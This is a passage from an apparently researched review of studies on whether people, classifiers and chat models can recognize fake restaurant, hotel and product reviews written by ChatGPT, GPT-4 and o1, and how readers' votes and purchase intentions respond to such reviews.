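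The 98% accuracy on new reviews has a different weakness, because many of the requests named no restaurant or dish and so gave ChatGPT no details to write about. The team examined DistilBERT with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a classifier's decision. Words such as "we" and "me", expressions of feeling and rude words such as "sucks" made it more likely to label a review as human, while "waitstaff", "knowledgeable" and "incredibly polite" made it more likely to label a review as ChatGPT's. The team also noticed that most of the new reviews contained the word "restaurant" and that ChatGPT often repeated itself when asked for several reviews.

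Mitrović and colleagues described ChatGPT's style as polite, impersonal and short on detail, but said it might write differently if asked to. The rephrased reviews support this caution. DistilBERT misclassified one as human-written partly because it contained "My", and another partly because it mentioned a milkshake. Someone who gave ChatGPT a real menu and asked for a personal tone would remove several of the clues behind the classifier's 98% accuracy.

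### ChatGPT's hotel reviews

In *I Slept Like a Baby*, Giorgi, Markowitz and colleagues (2023) used a model they call ChatGPT-3.5 to write 20 positive reviews for each of the 20 Chicago hotels in Ott and colleagues' 2011 study. This gave them 400 machine-written reviews to compare with Ott's 400 truthful reviews and the 400 fakes that people had written for pay. They asked for 120 words per review and got an average of 137. They also chose settings that discourage repetition, to make the reviews more varied.

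The researchers used existing programs to estimate 13 traits of the writer from each review, including age, gender, empathy and five dimensions of personality, rather than looking for telltale words directly. These programs were trained on social-media posts by people who had filled in questionnaires. Their estimates are rough, and for personality the correlation with the questionnaire answers was only 0.35 to 0.43. A language model has no age, so the scores are best read as a summary of word choice.

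On most traits, ChatGPT's reviews varied less than the human ones. The average review sounded like a fairly typical person of about 35, but the 400 reviews sounded too much like the same person. A platform that compares hundreds of reviews might notice this similarity, which a reader can't see in a single review.

Giorgi and colleagues then trained classifiers on the 13 scores and measured their performance by AUC. This is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen text of one kind above a randomly chosen text of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

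| Comparison | AUC |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 and truthful human reviews | 0.966 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 and deceptive human reviews | 0.925 |
| Truthful and deceptive human reviews | 0.678 |

The classifiers were far better at identifying reviews written by ChatGPT than deceptive reviews written by people. Among the demographic and personality scores, only empathy differed significantly between people's truthful and deceptive reviews. A hotel posting fake reviews would therefore have been more likely to evade this kind of software by paying people to write them than by using ChatGPT.

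Giorgi and colleagues also suggested that ChatGPT's reviews were closer to people's deceptive reviews than to their truthful ones, and reported that this held for 11 of 13 traits. Their published figures support this for only nine, in some cases by tiny margins. This is weak evidence that machine-written and human-written fakes share a style of deception.

All 400 reviews came from the same short request, with only the hotel's name changed. The high AUC values therefore show that ChatGPT-3.5 had a recognizable style when it answered a simple request, but not how well the method would work against someone who varied the request or asked the model to imitate a different guest each time.

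The team also used the ordinary chat page to ask ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 20 reviews of a hotel at a time, each about 120 words long. The reviews averaged only 53 words for ChatGPT-3.5 and 63 for GPT-4. GPT-4's reviews were closer than ChatGPT-3.5's to truthful human reviews on nine of the 13 traits, but further away on some others. The gap in empathy was 0.660 for ChatGPT-3.5 and 0.185 for GPT-4, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions. Results for GPT-3.5 therefore don't reliably predict results for GPT-4, even when the request is the same.

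*Linguistic Markers of Inherently False AI Communication and Intentionally False Human Communication* (Markowitz, Hancock and Bailenson, 2023) compared ChatGPT's hotel reviews with Ott's truthful and deceptive human-written ones. Giorgi and colleagues report that the machine-written reviews contained more positive emotion and more adjectives, had a more analytic style and were harder to read. In the title, "intentionally false" refers to reviews by people who know that the hotel stay never happened, while "inherently false" refers to a model's first-person account, which is false whatever anyone intended because a model can't have stayed anywhere.

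The model version is less certain here than for Mitrović and colleagues, where the date settles the question. Giorgi and colleagues call the model only "ChatGPT", and some ChatGPT users had access to GPT-4 by September 2023, when the article came out. The work began early enough that GPT-3.5 is likely.

### How little of the evidence concerns GPT-3.5

Of these research teams, only Giorgi and colleagues say they used GPT-3.5. The model that Mitrović and colleagues used can be identified only from the date. Neither team asked people to judge the reviews. The 57% accuracy comes from Gambetti and Han's test of GPT-3, not ChatGPT. Some of their reviews may have come from an early GPT-3.5 model, because they don't say which version of Davinci they used, and OpenAI later counted the newest versions as GPT-3.5. But half came from Curie, which is not a GPT-3.5 model.

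Datasets of reviews written by ChatGPT were still scarce in late 2023. *Detecting ChatGPT* (Dhaini, Poelman and Erdogan, 2023) listed ten datasets for recognizing ChatGPT's writing, and only the one by Mitrović and colleagues contained reviews. The others mostly contained exam answers, essays, scientific abstracts and replies to general questions.

*Ensemble learning approach for distinguishing human and computer-generated Arabic reviews* describes another study, which compared 4,000 real reviews of Facebook's mobile app with 2,013 written by ChatGPT. The best classifier used simple features such as length and sentiment and was 79% accurate. Calling every review real would have been 67% accurate. The description doesn't include the model version.

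*Man or Machine*, by Sagi and Jabotinsky, combined participants' judgments of machine-written movie reviews with measurements of the language, and discusses ChatGPT as an example of the new models. Unlike a hotel review, which depends on what happened during one guest's stay, a movie review can draw on published plots and criticism.

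## Reviews by later models instructed to imitate customers

Simple requests to ChatGPT produced polite, impersonal reviews that sounded much alike. In later studies, researchers gave newer models detailed instructions to imitate customers' writing, often with real reviews as a guide. In two of these studies, one with GPT-4 and one with OpenAI's o1, readers correctly judged whether a review was real or fake about half the time. In a third, also with GPT-4, they were right 71.5% of the time, so the strength of the model alone can't explain how well readers did.

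### GPT-4 and Yelp reviews

Kovács (2024), in *The Turing test of online reviews*, tested whether people could recognize restaurant reviews written by GPT-4. In a pilot study using a fairly simple prompt, GPT-4 wrote at length unless told to be brief, and participants often identified the human reviews by their typos, odd spellings and words in capitals. Kovács then asked GPT-4 for shorter reviews with similar flaws.

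For the first experiment, he took real Yelp reviews from 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and had GPT-4 write about the same restaurants in a similar style and length. He mixed 100 of the GPT-4 reviews with 100 real ones and recruited 151 people through Prolific. Anyone who classified at least 16 of 20 reviews correctly would earn a bonus, according to *AI Can Write a More Believable Restaurant Review Than a Human Can*, a Yale article from May 2024 that the Association of American Universities republished. Yale Alumni Magazine's *AI gives itself five stars* reports that participants were right only about half the time.

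Six of the 151 participants earned the bonus by getting at least 16 of 20 answers right. Someone guessing would have about a 0.6% chance of doing that, so guessing alone would produce about one winner. Because six is far more than that, a few participants could probably tell real reviews from generated ones. Younger participants did somewhat better than older ones.

In the second experiment, GPT-4 had to invent a visit instead of imitating one particular review. Kovács selected ten real reviews for each of 100 restaurants and told GPT-4 to write fictional reviews without reusing their wording. Another 150 people rated reviews on a five-point scale from "most likely human" to "most likely AI". They judged 64% of GPT-4's reviews to be human, compared with 53% of the real ones. GPT-4 could apparently still take dishes and other details from the real reviews, but a newly opened restaurant would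 not have any reviews to draw on.

Kovács concluded that people cannot recognize AI-written reviews. However, if readers had noticed no difference, they would have called both kinds human equally often. The 11-point gap suggests that they did notice something but drew the wrong conclusion from it. They were also more confident when they mistook an AI-written review for a human one. Researchers call this "AI hyperrealism", a term they also use for computer-generated faces that people find more real than human ones.

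Readers struggled to recognize reviews by GPT-2 and GPT-3, so the evidence on reviews doesn't support what Kovács told Yale, that earlier machine-written text "was so bad, we could always tell".

Detectors also failed to identify GPT-4's reviews. Copyleaks, a commercial detector, labeled all 102 reviews in the test as human, according to Romance Scams Now's *No Product Reviews Can Be Trusted* (2024). ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* mentions the short length of reviews as a possible reason. This is a poor result for ready-made detectors, but it doesn't show how well one trained on GPT-4's reviews would do.

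### o1 and Amazon reviews

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues at the University of Nottingham ran a similar test with Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They first analyzed how customers write. Reviews in their sample averaged 30 words, and spelling mistakes were common. They then instructed o1, a newer model than GPT-4, to follow these patterns and gave it each product's description, price and features.

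The test consisted of 25 real reviews and 25 written by o1. The 288 participants came from a sample that reflected the UK population by age, sex and ethnicity. Each read all 50 reviews in random order next to product information, labeled each one "Real" or "Fake" and rated their confidence.

Readers correctly told real reviews from fakes 50.8% of the time. They called 65.8% of the real reviews real, but also 64.2% of the fakes written by o1. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Guessing on 50 reviews would give √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 points, which suggests that few readers, if any, had real skill at the task.

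Participants' confidence averaged 67 out of 100 and had no significant link with accuracy. Younger participants did slightly better, but age accounted for less than 2% of the variation in scores (a correlation of −0.137). People familiar with language models did no better than others.

Tiredness probably doesn't explain the low score. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found that accuracy on news articles fell after about 30 judgments. But in the Nottingham test, accuracy rose slightly as participants worked through the reviews, then leveled off at about 51.5%.

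### Distrust of glowing reviews

The participants' answers depended much more on a review's star rating than on who or what had written it. As ratings rose, fewer people recognized real reviews as real (a correlation of −0.72) and more people caught the fakes (0.75). Both results come from a habit of suspecting very positive reviews, which Meng and colleagues call "scepticism bias".

This habit helps readers catch glowing fakes, but they also reject glowing reviews by real customers and tend to believe negative fakes, so it does not necessarily make them more accurate. The participants were still trusting overall, calling about 65% of all the reviews real, much like the students in Ott and colleagues' study.

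In two studies of restaurant reviews, people's accuracy in telling genuine reviews from AI-written ones was close to chance. Fröhnel, Santelmann and Zarnekow (2025), in *Genuine or Fake?*, collected 906 judgments from 151 consumers, who were 53.2% accurate overall and especially bad at detecting negative AI-written fakes. Tuomi, Zainal Abidin and colleagues (2025), in *Convincingness of AI-Generated Restaurant Reviews*, collected 800 judgments. Their participants generally trusted negative reviews more than positive ones, whether a person or a model had written them.

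Readers have some reason to distrust praise. Meng and colleagues cite a 2023 study for the UK government, which estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping sites was fake and that most of these were positive. But readers who mainly distrust praise are less likely to suspect fake negative reviews that a business posts about a competitor. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) provides weak evidence that some businesses may be doing this. On Trustpilot, unverified reviews became more negative relative to verified ones in the week after OpenAI released new models, though the researchers could not observe which reviews a model had written.

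The wording of the Nottingham test may have exaggerated the bias. Participants had to imagine that they were flagging suspicious reviews for Amazon's quality assurance department, but "Fake" was supposed to mean only "AI-generated". Someone who thought that a seller had paid a person to write a glowing review might well have answered "Fake", and the researchers would have counted that as a mistake if a person had written it.

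### How well the real and fake reviews matched

Meng and colleagues compared the two sets of reviews on 13 measures, including length, star rating and number of mistakes. They found no significant differences and described the sets as similar, even though the fake reviews averaged 66 words and the real ones 36.

The comparison used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. For length, this could be the gap between the share of real reviews and the share of fakes that have fewer than 40 words. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets had come from the same source. Researchers usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

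With only 25 reviews in each set, the gap must reach 40 percentage points to be significant. The published p-value for length, 0.156, corresponds to a gap of 32 points. A test this small can easily miss large differences, so it does not show that the reviews were well matched.

The p-value for star ratings was also 0.156. Participants distrusted praise, so they were more likely to reject the real reviews, which averaged 4.4 stars, and to believe the fakes, which averaged 3.9. This probably lowered their scores, and with equal ratings they might have done somewhat better than 50.8%.

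All 25 fakes also came from one model with one set of instructions. With so many participants, the average for these reviews is precise to within about one percentage point, but it may not hold for other reviews. Ratings strongly influenced participants' judgments, so another 25 fakes with a different mix of stars could have given a noticeably different result. Meng and colleagues recommend that future studies use several models and different ways of generating the reviews.

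### Chat models as judges

The Nottingham team also gave the 50 reviews to seven chat models, with the same product information except for the pictures. Each model judged every review three times.

| Judge | Real reviews called real | Fakes caught | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 288 participants | 65.8% | 35.8% | 50.8% |
| o1 | 100% | 1.3% | 50.0% |
| Grok-3 | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 89.3% | 9.3% | 50.0% |
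| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 84.0% | 9.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 86.7% | 8.0% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7% | 30.7% | 38.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80.0% | 6.7% | 35.6% |

The lowest accuracy, 35.6% for Gemma, is probably a mistake, because the other two figures in its row imply about 43%.

Most of the models called nearly every review real. Grok-3 called all of them real, and o1 mistook almost all of its own reviews for real ones. Their 50% accuracy is similar to the participants' but much less useful, because a platform that relied on either model would catch almost no fakes. The models also tended to treat longer reviews as real. This made them more accurate on the real reviews but less accurate on o1's, which were longer on average.

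Unlike the other models, DeepSeek-R1 flagged more real reviews as fake (61%) than actual fakes (31%), so someone who reversed its answers would have been right more than 60% of the time. With only 50 reviews, this may be a coincidence, but the texts may also have differed in ways that software could use to tell them apart.

The study's subtitle, which describes fake reviews as "indistinguishable to humans and machines", overstates the result for machines. The chat models judged the reviews without being trained on examples of o1's reviews, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that differently worded prompts might have changed the answers. They did not test a classifier built for this task. In *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026) trained one on reviews by six models, some of which were told to include human-like mistakes. It reached an F-score of 99.98% on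 other reviews from the same collection but did badly on texts from elsewhere.

### GPT-4's hotel reviews in ten languages

Ignat, Xu and Mihalcea (2024), in *MAiDE-up*, tested people and a purpose-built classifier on reviews by GPT-4. They collected 10,000 real Booking.com reviews of hotels in ten capital cities, 1,000 in each of ten languages, and had GPT-4 write another 10,000. Each set was half positive and half negative. They told GPT-4 to write as a tourist and native speaker of the language, and showed it real reviews as examples. The 10,000 fakes cost $250 to $300, or up to three cents each.

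Ten native speakers judged 200 of the reviews, half of them fake, and were right 71.5% of the time. The margin of error on 200 judgments is about six points, so they did clearly better than chance. They found the task hard and tended to label complex or formal reviews as AI-written.

These judges probably did better than Kovács's participants partly because of the instructions given to GPT-4. Kovács asked it for typos and other quirks, while Ignat and colleagues asked it to keep its style, tone and sentence structure consistent. In quality checks, native speakers noticed that some Korean, Romanian and Spanish reviews sounded formal and that some Chinese ones contained nonsensical phrases. Practice may also have helped, if the judges were the same native speakers who had checked samples of both kinds of review earlier in the project. They would then have known better than most customers what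 to look for.

The best classifier was a fine-tuned version of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. After training on 16,000 reviews, it was 94.8% accurate on the rest. With only 200 training reviews, 20 in each language, it reached 76.6%, and most of the improvement came from the first 2,000. Jawahar and colleagues' detector for GPT-2's reviews needed many more examples. GPT-4 writes far better than GPT-2, but good writing can still follow a regular pattern that software learns quickly.

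The classifier and human readers also seem to have different weaknesses. When Ignat and colleagues trained the classifier on few examples, it was 79.9% accurate on positive reviews and 82.6% on negative ones. The difference is small but statistically significant, and they suggest that GPT-4 was better at writing praise than criticism. People in the other studies had more trouble with negative fakes, so a platform that used both software and human moderators might catch some fakes that either would miss alone.

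### How much depends on the instructions

The most direct evidence that instructions matter comes from Kovács. After his pilot, he removed some of the clues readers had relied on by changing the instructions while keeping the same model. Different instructions could also explain why his results differ from those of Ignat and colleagues, but the two studies used different websites, languages and judges as well.

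Fake reviews may not always need deliberate mistakes to be convincing. In *Authentic or Fabricated* (2025), researchers trained a model on 23,500 reviews from a major online platform and used it to write both polished restaurant reviews and reviews with human-like errors. They randomly assigned 302 participants to read polished reviews, reviews with errors, or real reviews. The groups did not differ significantly in how fake they found the reviews, and all three types increased people's intention to visit the restaurant. Training on thousands of real reviews may already have given the model a customer's style, so that adding errors made little difference.

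A model also doesn't need to be especially large to write text that passes as human. Loth and colleagues collected judgments from 1,054 people on news articles by six models, the smallest of which had seven billion parameters, one twenty-fifth as many as the largest GPT-3. Participants could not reliably distinguish any of the models' articles from human ones. The study tested news articles rather than reviews, but its result makes it less likely that only the most powerful models can write convincing fakes.

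Recent research has done little to check the findings on reviews. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) examined 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on whether people can recognize AI-generated content. Only the studies by Fröhnel and Tuomi concerned consumer reviews, and both date from 2025, so the survey contains no 2026 replication of Kovács's or Meng's experiment. In two of the 24 results on text of all kinds, people did significantly better than chance. But Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of judges rather than the number of judgments, which makes it hard for a small study's result to count as above chance.

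One of the two positive results suggests that a warning can help. Participants were about 85% accurate when they knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot, compared with 52% when they did not. That study had only 21 participants, and a conversation gives people more evidence than a short review does.

Kovács and Ignat's team used GPT-4 and Meng's team used o1, so their figures don't show how often GPT-3.5 fools readers. But they give more reason to think that simple requests were part of the reason software so easily recognized GPT-3.5's new reviews in the studies by Mitrović's and Giorgi's teams. To show how much the model itself matters, researchers would need to give GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same detailed instructions and test the reviews on the same readers.

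## How readers rate AI-written reviews on Yelp and Amazon

In most tests so far, readers knew that some reviews were fake and tried to pick them out. On Yelp and Amazon, people read reviews to choose a restaurant or product, and can vote for those they find useful or helpful. Knight, Bart and Yang (2025) used these votes in *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content* to study how readers respond to AI-written reviews. After ChatGPT's release, reviews that a detector labeled as AI-written got fewer votes than others. The team's experiments suggest that readers rate a review lower mainly because they suspect it is fake, not because of the writing.

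### Votes before and after ChatGPT

The Yelp data contain 79,233 reviews of restaurants in San Francisco, where the team expected people to try ChatGPT early. The reviews date from January 2022 to August 2023, and the count leaves out the 23% that were too short for the detector. The Amazon data contain 124,513 reviews of camera, photo and video products, with at most ten per product, mostly from 2018 to 2023.

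The team used ZeroGPT, an online detector, to label the reviews. It flagged about 1.5% of Yelp reviews before ChatGPT's release, up to 3.5% in early 2023 and about 2.3% in July 2023. On Amazon, the share rose from about 3% to 6%. Most of the flags from before ChatGPT's release must have been false alarms, though a few reviewers may have used older models. A flag doesn't show which model wrote a review, but GPT-4 didn't come out until March 2023, so GPT-3.5 probably accounts for much of the early rise.

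After the release, flagged reviews got fewer "useful" votes than other reviews on Yelp (by 16.6% of a standard deviation) and fewer "helpful" votes on Amazon (by 14.2% of a standard deviation). These figures account for differences in length, star rating, tone and price range.

The 16.6% is a fraction of a standard deviation, which measures how widely the votes vary, so it doesn't mean 16.6% fewer votes. The standard deviation on Yelp is 5.51 votes, so the gap is about 0.9 votes, and the average review has 1.33. On Amazon, the gap is about 4.6 votes and the average is 6.52. More than half of the Yelp reviews had no "useful" votes, and a few had a great many.

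These comparisons don't adjust for a review's age, which is a serious weakness. The team collected the data in September and October 2023, so a review from that spring had only a few months to attract votes. The reviews flagged after ChatGPT's release are all recent, but the unflagged reviews include many older ones, so the flagged reviews would have fewer votes even if readers liked them just as much. When the team adjusted for writing style, the Amazon gap fell from 14.2% to 7.6% of a standard deviation.

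### Following the same reviewer over time

To deal with the age problem, Knight and colleagues compared reviewers with themselves, using a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that Anna's reviews averaged 2.0 votes before ChatGPT's release and 1.4 afterwards, and that ZeroGPT never flagged any of them. Ben's average fell from 2.0 to 1.1, and ZeroGPT flagged some of his later reviews. Anna's drop of 0.6 votes shows how much lower the averages are for newer reviews in general. Ben's drop is 0.9, so the method attributes the extra 0.3 to his apparent use of AI. It doesn't matter whether Ben was always a weaker writer, because the comparison is with his own earlier reviews. (The names and numbers are invented.)

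The real Yelp comparison covered nearly 5,000 reviewers. When the flagged share of a reviewer's work rose by one standard deviation, "useful" votes fell by 6.5% of a standard deviation. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 16.6%, which is the difference between a flagged review and an unflagged one. If ZeroGPT flags about 2% of reviews, one standard deviation in the flagged share is at most 14 percentage points, so the 6.5% reflects a much smaller change than a switch to writing every review with AI. On Amazon, the team could follow fewer than 1,300 reviewers, and the estimated drop of 3.3% could easily be due to chance.

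The Yelp result is the best field evidence in the study. Reviewers whose later reviews ZeroGPT flagged had not been getting fewer votes before ChatGPT came out, which makes it less likely that they were just worse reviewers. But something else may have changed when they began using AI. For example, they may have put in less effort or reviewed less popular restaurants. The team also had to identify Yelp reviewers by first name, last initial and place, so it may have sometimes counted several people as one reviewer.

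The results for Yelp's "Elite" reviewers are harder to interpret. In the same-reviewer comparison, the penalty was 17.2% for reviewers without the Elite badge and almost zero for those with it. Knight and colleagues suggest that the badge reassures readers. However, in the simpler comparison of flagged and unflagged reviews, the penalty was larger for Elite reviewers (20.3%) than for others (9.1%). The team attributes this to the weaker Elite reviewers being the ones who took up AI. That may be right, but because the result reverses with the method, it is weak evidence for recommending badges.

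### When the detector is wrong

If ZeroGPT kept wrongly flagging about 1.5% of Yelp reviews as AI-written after ChatGPT's release, people wrote about two thirds of the reviews it flagged in July 2023 (1.5 out of every 2.3). By the same reasoning, people wrote about half of the flagged Amazon reviews.

Such errors usually make a real effect look smaller, because human-written reviews dilute the flagged group. But dilution can't fully explain the Yelp figures. Before any adjustments, the flagged reviews had about 0.6 fewer votes than the others. If the human-written two thirds of the flagged reviews had as many votes as the unflagged ones, the AI-written third would need to have about 1.7 fewer votes each, which is more than the 1.33 votes the average review has.

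The falsely flagged reviews therefore probably had fewer votes too, presumably in part because they were new. Readers who had heard of ChatGPT may also have begun to suspect people who write like it. Knight and colleagues suggest that their estimates may be a lower bound, because readers often fail to recognize AI text. They estimate that if readers always recognized it, its perceived usefulness would fall by a full standard deviation. Across individual Yelp reviews, a standard deviation is 5.51 votes, far more than most reviews receive.

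### The same review with a different label

The votes can't show whether readers disliked the writing or the idea that a machine had produced it. To separate the two, Knight and colleagues ran preregistered experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data. They took 25 Yelp reviews that ZeroGPT had not flagged as AI-written and asked ChatGPT to rewrite each one. They don't give the model version.

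Each of 292 participants read two reviews, either both originals or both rewrites. The researchers told them that the customer had written the reviews, or that ChatGPT had, whether or not this was true. Participants then rated the reviews from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table shows how the ratings differed from those for a customer's review with a truthful label:

| Who wrote the review, and what readers were told | Authentic | Useful | Persuasive |
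|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, labeled as the customer's | −0.13 | +0.14 | +0.26 |
| ChatGPT, labeled as ChatGPT's | −1.77 | −0.64 | −0.40 |
| Customer, labeled as ChatGPT's | −2.53 | −1.54 | −1.06 |

When participants believed that a customer had written the review, they rated ChatGPT's version about as highly as the original, and none of the small differences was significant. The ChatGPT label lowered the ratings of both versions. Knight and colleagues concluded that readers rate a review lower when they believe AI wrote it, whether or not it did.

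That summary fits the results under the "customer" label, but the real author did seem to matter under the "ChatGPT" label. There, customers' own reviews scored 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than ChatGPT's rewrites on every quality. Perhaps personal details sound dishonest when readers think a machine made them up, though the team did not test this.

The rewrites also kept the customers' experiences. The experiment therefore shows that ChatGPT's wording does not put readers off, but it did not test how they would respond to a review of an invented visit. The results changed how the team described its work. In an earlier version, *Generative AI and User-Generated Content* (2023), Knight and Bart asked how AI had affected the quality of reviews, while the 2025 title refers to perceived quality.

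### Whether the visit happened

In another experiment, the team tested whether readers dislike AI in general or suspect that AI-written reviews are fake. The 587 participants read only human-written reviews, which the researchers attributed to the customer, to ChatGPT, or to the customer with editing by ChatGPT. The researchers also told half the participants that the review was based on a "verified in-person experience".

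The team had planned to exclude people in the verified groups who did not believe that the visit had happened. This removed 86 of the 1,174 ratings, all from the verified groups. The published appendix also gives the results with everyone included. In this table, the comparison is with a review that participants thought a customer had written, with no mention of verification:

| What readers were told | Authentic | Helpful | Persuasive |
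|---|---|---|---|
| Written by ChatGPT | −1.35 | −0.84 | −0.88 |
| The same, verified, without doubters | −0.30 | +0.07 | −0.06 |
| The same, verified, everyone | −0.78 | −0.36 | −0.46 |
| Edited by ChatGPT | −0.71 | −0.64 | −0.70 |
| The same, verified, without doubters | −0.26 | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| The same, verified, everyone | −0.60 | −0.42 | −0.55 |

Among all participants, verification removed roughly half of the penalty for reviews "written by ChatGPT", and less for reviews that ChatGPT had supposedly only edited. Knight and colleagues emphasize that verification almost eliminates the penalty when people who doubted the visit are excluded. But that compares people who believed in the visit with groups that still contain skeptics, so the figures for everyone are a better guide to what a "verified" label would achieve. Suspicion that the reviews are fake seems to explain much of the low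 ratings, but not all.

### How poor guesses can still cost votes

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, readers correctly told real reviews from AI-written ones only about half the time. This is consistent with Yelp readers giving AI-written reviews fewer votes, because a small tendency that barely improves one reader's guess can still change the total across hundreds of readers.

In their last experiment, Knight and colleagues measured this tendency by showing 286 people six unlabeled reviews each, drawn from 25 that ZeroGPT had flagged and 25 that it had not. Participants were 6.8 percentage points more likely to think that AI had written most of a review if ZeroGPT had flagged it.

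Suppose that 1,000 people read a human-written review and 40% of them suspect AI. Another 1,000 read an AI-written review and 46.8% suspect it. Nobody votes for a review they suspect, and 2% of the others vote "useful":

- The human-written review gets 600 × 0.02 = 12 votes.
- The AI-written review gets 532 × 0.02 ≈ 10.6 votes, about 11% fewer.

On an equal mix of the two, these readers would be right 53.4% of the time, which is close to chance. The numbers other than the 6.8-point gap are invented, but the example shows that both findings can be true.

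Weak suspicion probably can't explain the full difference on Yelp, where the unadjusted gap of 0.6 votes is over 40% of the average. The platforms' ranking systems could widen a small gap, because reviews with more votes may appear more prominently and then attract still more. The rest may come from differences in the reviews' age or content.

The flagged reviews also scored slightly lower for authenticity (by 0.18 points) and sincerity (by 0.16). Most of the difference came from participants who thought AI had written the reviews. But participants rated each review before guessing who wrote it, so some may have called a review AI-written because they already disliked it.

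The University of South Florida (2025) describes five experiments by Yin, Bond and Zhang as evidence that readers' truth bias persists unless there are strong signs of deception. A fake without such signs may avoid the penalty entirely. In Kovács's second experiment, readers judged GPT-4's reviews to be human more often than they did real ones, so the same mechanism would give the fakes extra votes. ZeroGPT might also miss such reviews, and Knight and colleagues would then have counted them as human. Their field results therefore apply to AI text that a detector can recognize, and are weak evidence about carefully disguised fakes.

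### Honest customers who use AI

Some of the reviews correctly flagged as AI-written may well have been honest. Knight and colleagues found that flagged reviews had much the same mix of star ratings as the rest. Widespread fraud would probably have produced an excess of five-star or one-star reviews, so the similar ratings fit better with honest use of AI and false alarms.

*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews* (Gu and Spann, 2025) uses Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 to compare reviews written with and without access to it. Gu and Spann analyzed 117,816 Tripadvisor hotel reviews, according to Science Says' *AI-written reviews are more extreme* (2026). When people could use ChatGPT, they posted 2% more reviews, and the reviews were 9% longer. One- and two-star reviews were also more harshly worded. This suggests that some guests used AI to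 write about real stays, although the data don't show which reviews came from guests and which from fraudsters.

Reviews can also get fewer helpfulness votes when readers don't suspect fraud. In April 2023, Yelp introduced an AI tool that reminds customers to cover food, service and ambiance as they write, and ticks off each topic, but leaves all the writing to them. *AI in the Pen* (Wang, Liang and Wei, 2025), a study of 1.56 million restaurant reviews from seven US cities, estimates that the tool made reviews 4.8% longer but reduced helpfulness votes by 3.7%, probably because the text became more complex and harder to read.

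The tool arrived midway through Knight and colleagues' study period, but it affected reviewers in general, so the same-reviewer comparison should remove most of its influence. Still, it shows that votes may drop because readers find the writing tiresome rather than because they distrust it. Wang and colleagues found larger declines among experienced reviewers, whereas Knight and colleagues found almost no penalty for Elite reviewers in their stricter comparison.

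If suspicion does lower votes, honest customers lose votes too. In the experiment with verification, participants rated customers' own reviews lower when they thought ChatGPT had edited them. Fraudsters may be hurt less, because a fake five-star review raises a restaurant's average rating even if nobody finds the text useful.

### Do AI-written fakes change what people buy?

No published study appears to have measured sales caused by model-written fake reviews. Knight and colleagues asked participants in two of their experiments how willing they were to buy, but did not report the answers. Their persuasiveness ratings are only indirect evidence of any effect on sales.

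In the study with 302 participants, real restaurant reviews, polished model-written ones and ones with human-like mistakes all increased people's intention to visit. The increases did not differ significantly.

The star ratings may explain much of the increase. Participants first gave their intention after seeing only a picture of the restaurant and its four-star rating, and then read five-star reviews, so the experiment can't show how much the text added. The three kinds of review may also differ in persuasiveness despite the lack of a significant difference, because with about 100 people per group, only a difference of more than about a quarter of a standard deviation would be significant. The increase is also in stated intentions, and people who say they would visit a restaurant often don't.

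Other research on AI-written reviews has also not measured sales. *Positive Effects of Negative Disclosure* (2025) found that the effect of negative AI-generated reviews on attitudes to a product depends on the product and the influencer. Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Deciphering the Impact of AI-Generated Fake Reviews on Consumer Behavior*, registered an experiment that varies the share of fake reviews and measures how much people are willing to pay.

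Researchers have measured how AI-written summaries of reviews affect real purchases. These summaries differ from fake reviews because a platform publishes them openly and bases them on existing reviews. Wang, Tong and Dong (2025), in *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews*, found that the summaries increased the purchase rate in a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com. *When AI Disclosure Backfires* describes an experiment with 152,634 users of a car-sales site, which tested how labeling summaries as AI-generated affects dealer appointments and purchases. AI text can evidently influence buyers, but these experiments don't show how an invented customer's story would affect them.

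There is better evidence that fake reviews in general change what people buy. In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (2023), Akesson, Hahn and colleagues had 10,000 people in the UK choose among five equally priced products, one of them inferior, on a copy of an Amazon-like site. Participants had a real stake in their choice. Axios' *Fake online reviews lead shoppers to overpay, new study says* (2022), which seems to describe an early version of this research, reported that fake reviews made people more likely to buy inferior products and cost them 12 cents per dollar spent.

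In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) model how Amazon shoppers respond to reviews they may not trust. Their simulations indicate that fake reviews shift sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones and harm shoppers mostly by misleading them into worse purchases. Neither study isolates the effect of a language model's writing.

Lerman and colleagues studied ratings on Trustpilot, rather than sales, and found a small shift. After OpenAI cut prices or released new models, the average unverified rating fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified ones, and the share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points. The researchers expected AI-written reviews to be more alike, but they found no significant change in how similar reviews were.

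An experiment like the one by Akesson and colleagues could fill the gap. Researchers could show one group of shoppers genuine reviews, another group fakes by paid writers, and a third group fakes by a named model. They could keep the star ratings the same and compare what each group buys with their own money.

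## Tweets and short messages written by GPT-3

There is more direct evidence of how short model-written messages change opinions than of how model-written reviews change purchases. Readers can't check the experience described in a fake review, but they can compare the claim or argument in a tweet about vaccines or a message about sanctions on China with what they already know and believe.

In the best-known experiment, people judging whether tweets were true believed GPT-3's false tweets only slightly more often than false tweets written by humans. Two other projects found that messages written by GPT-3 and early GPT-3.5 models could shift people's stated views on policies.

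### True and false tweets on 11 topics

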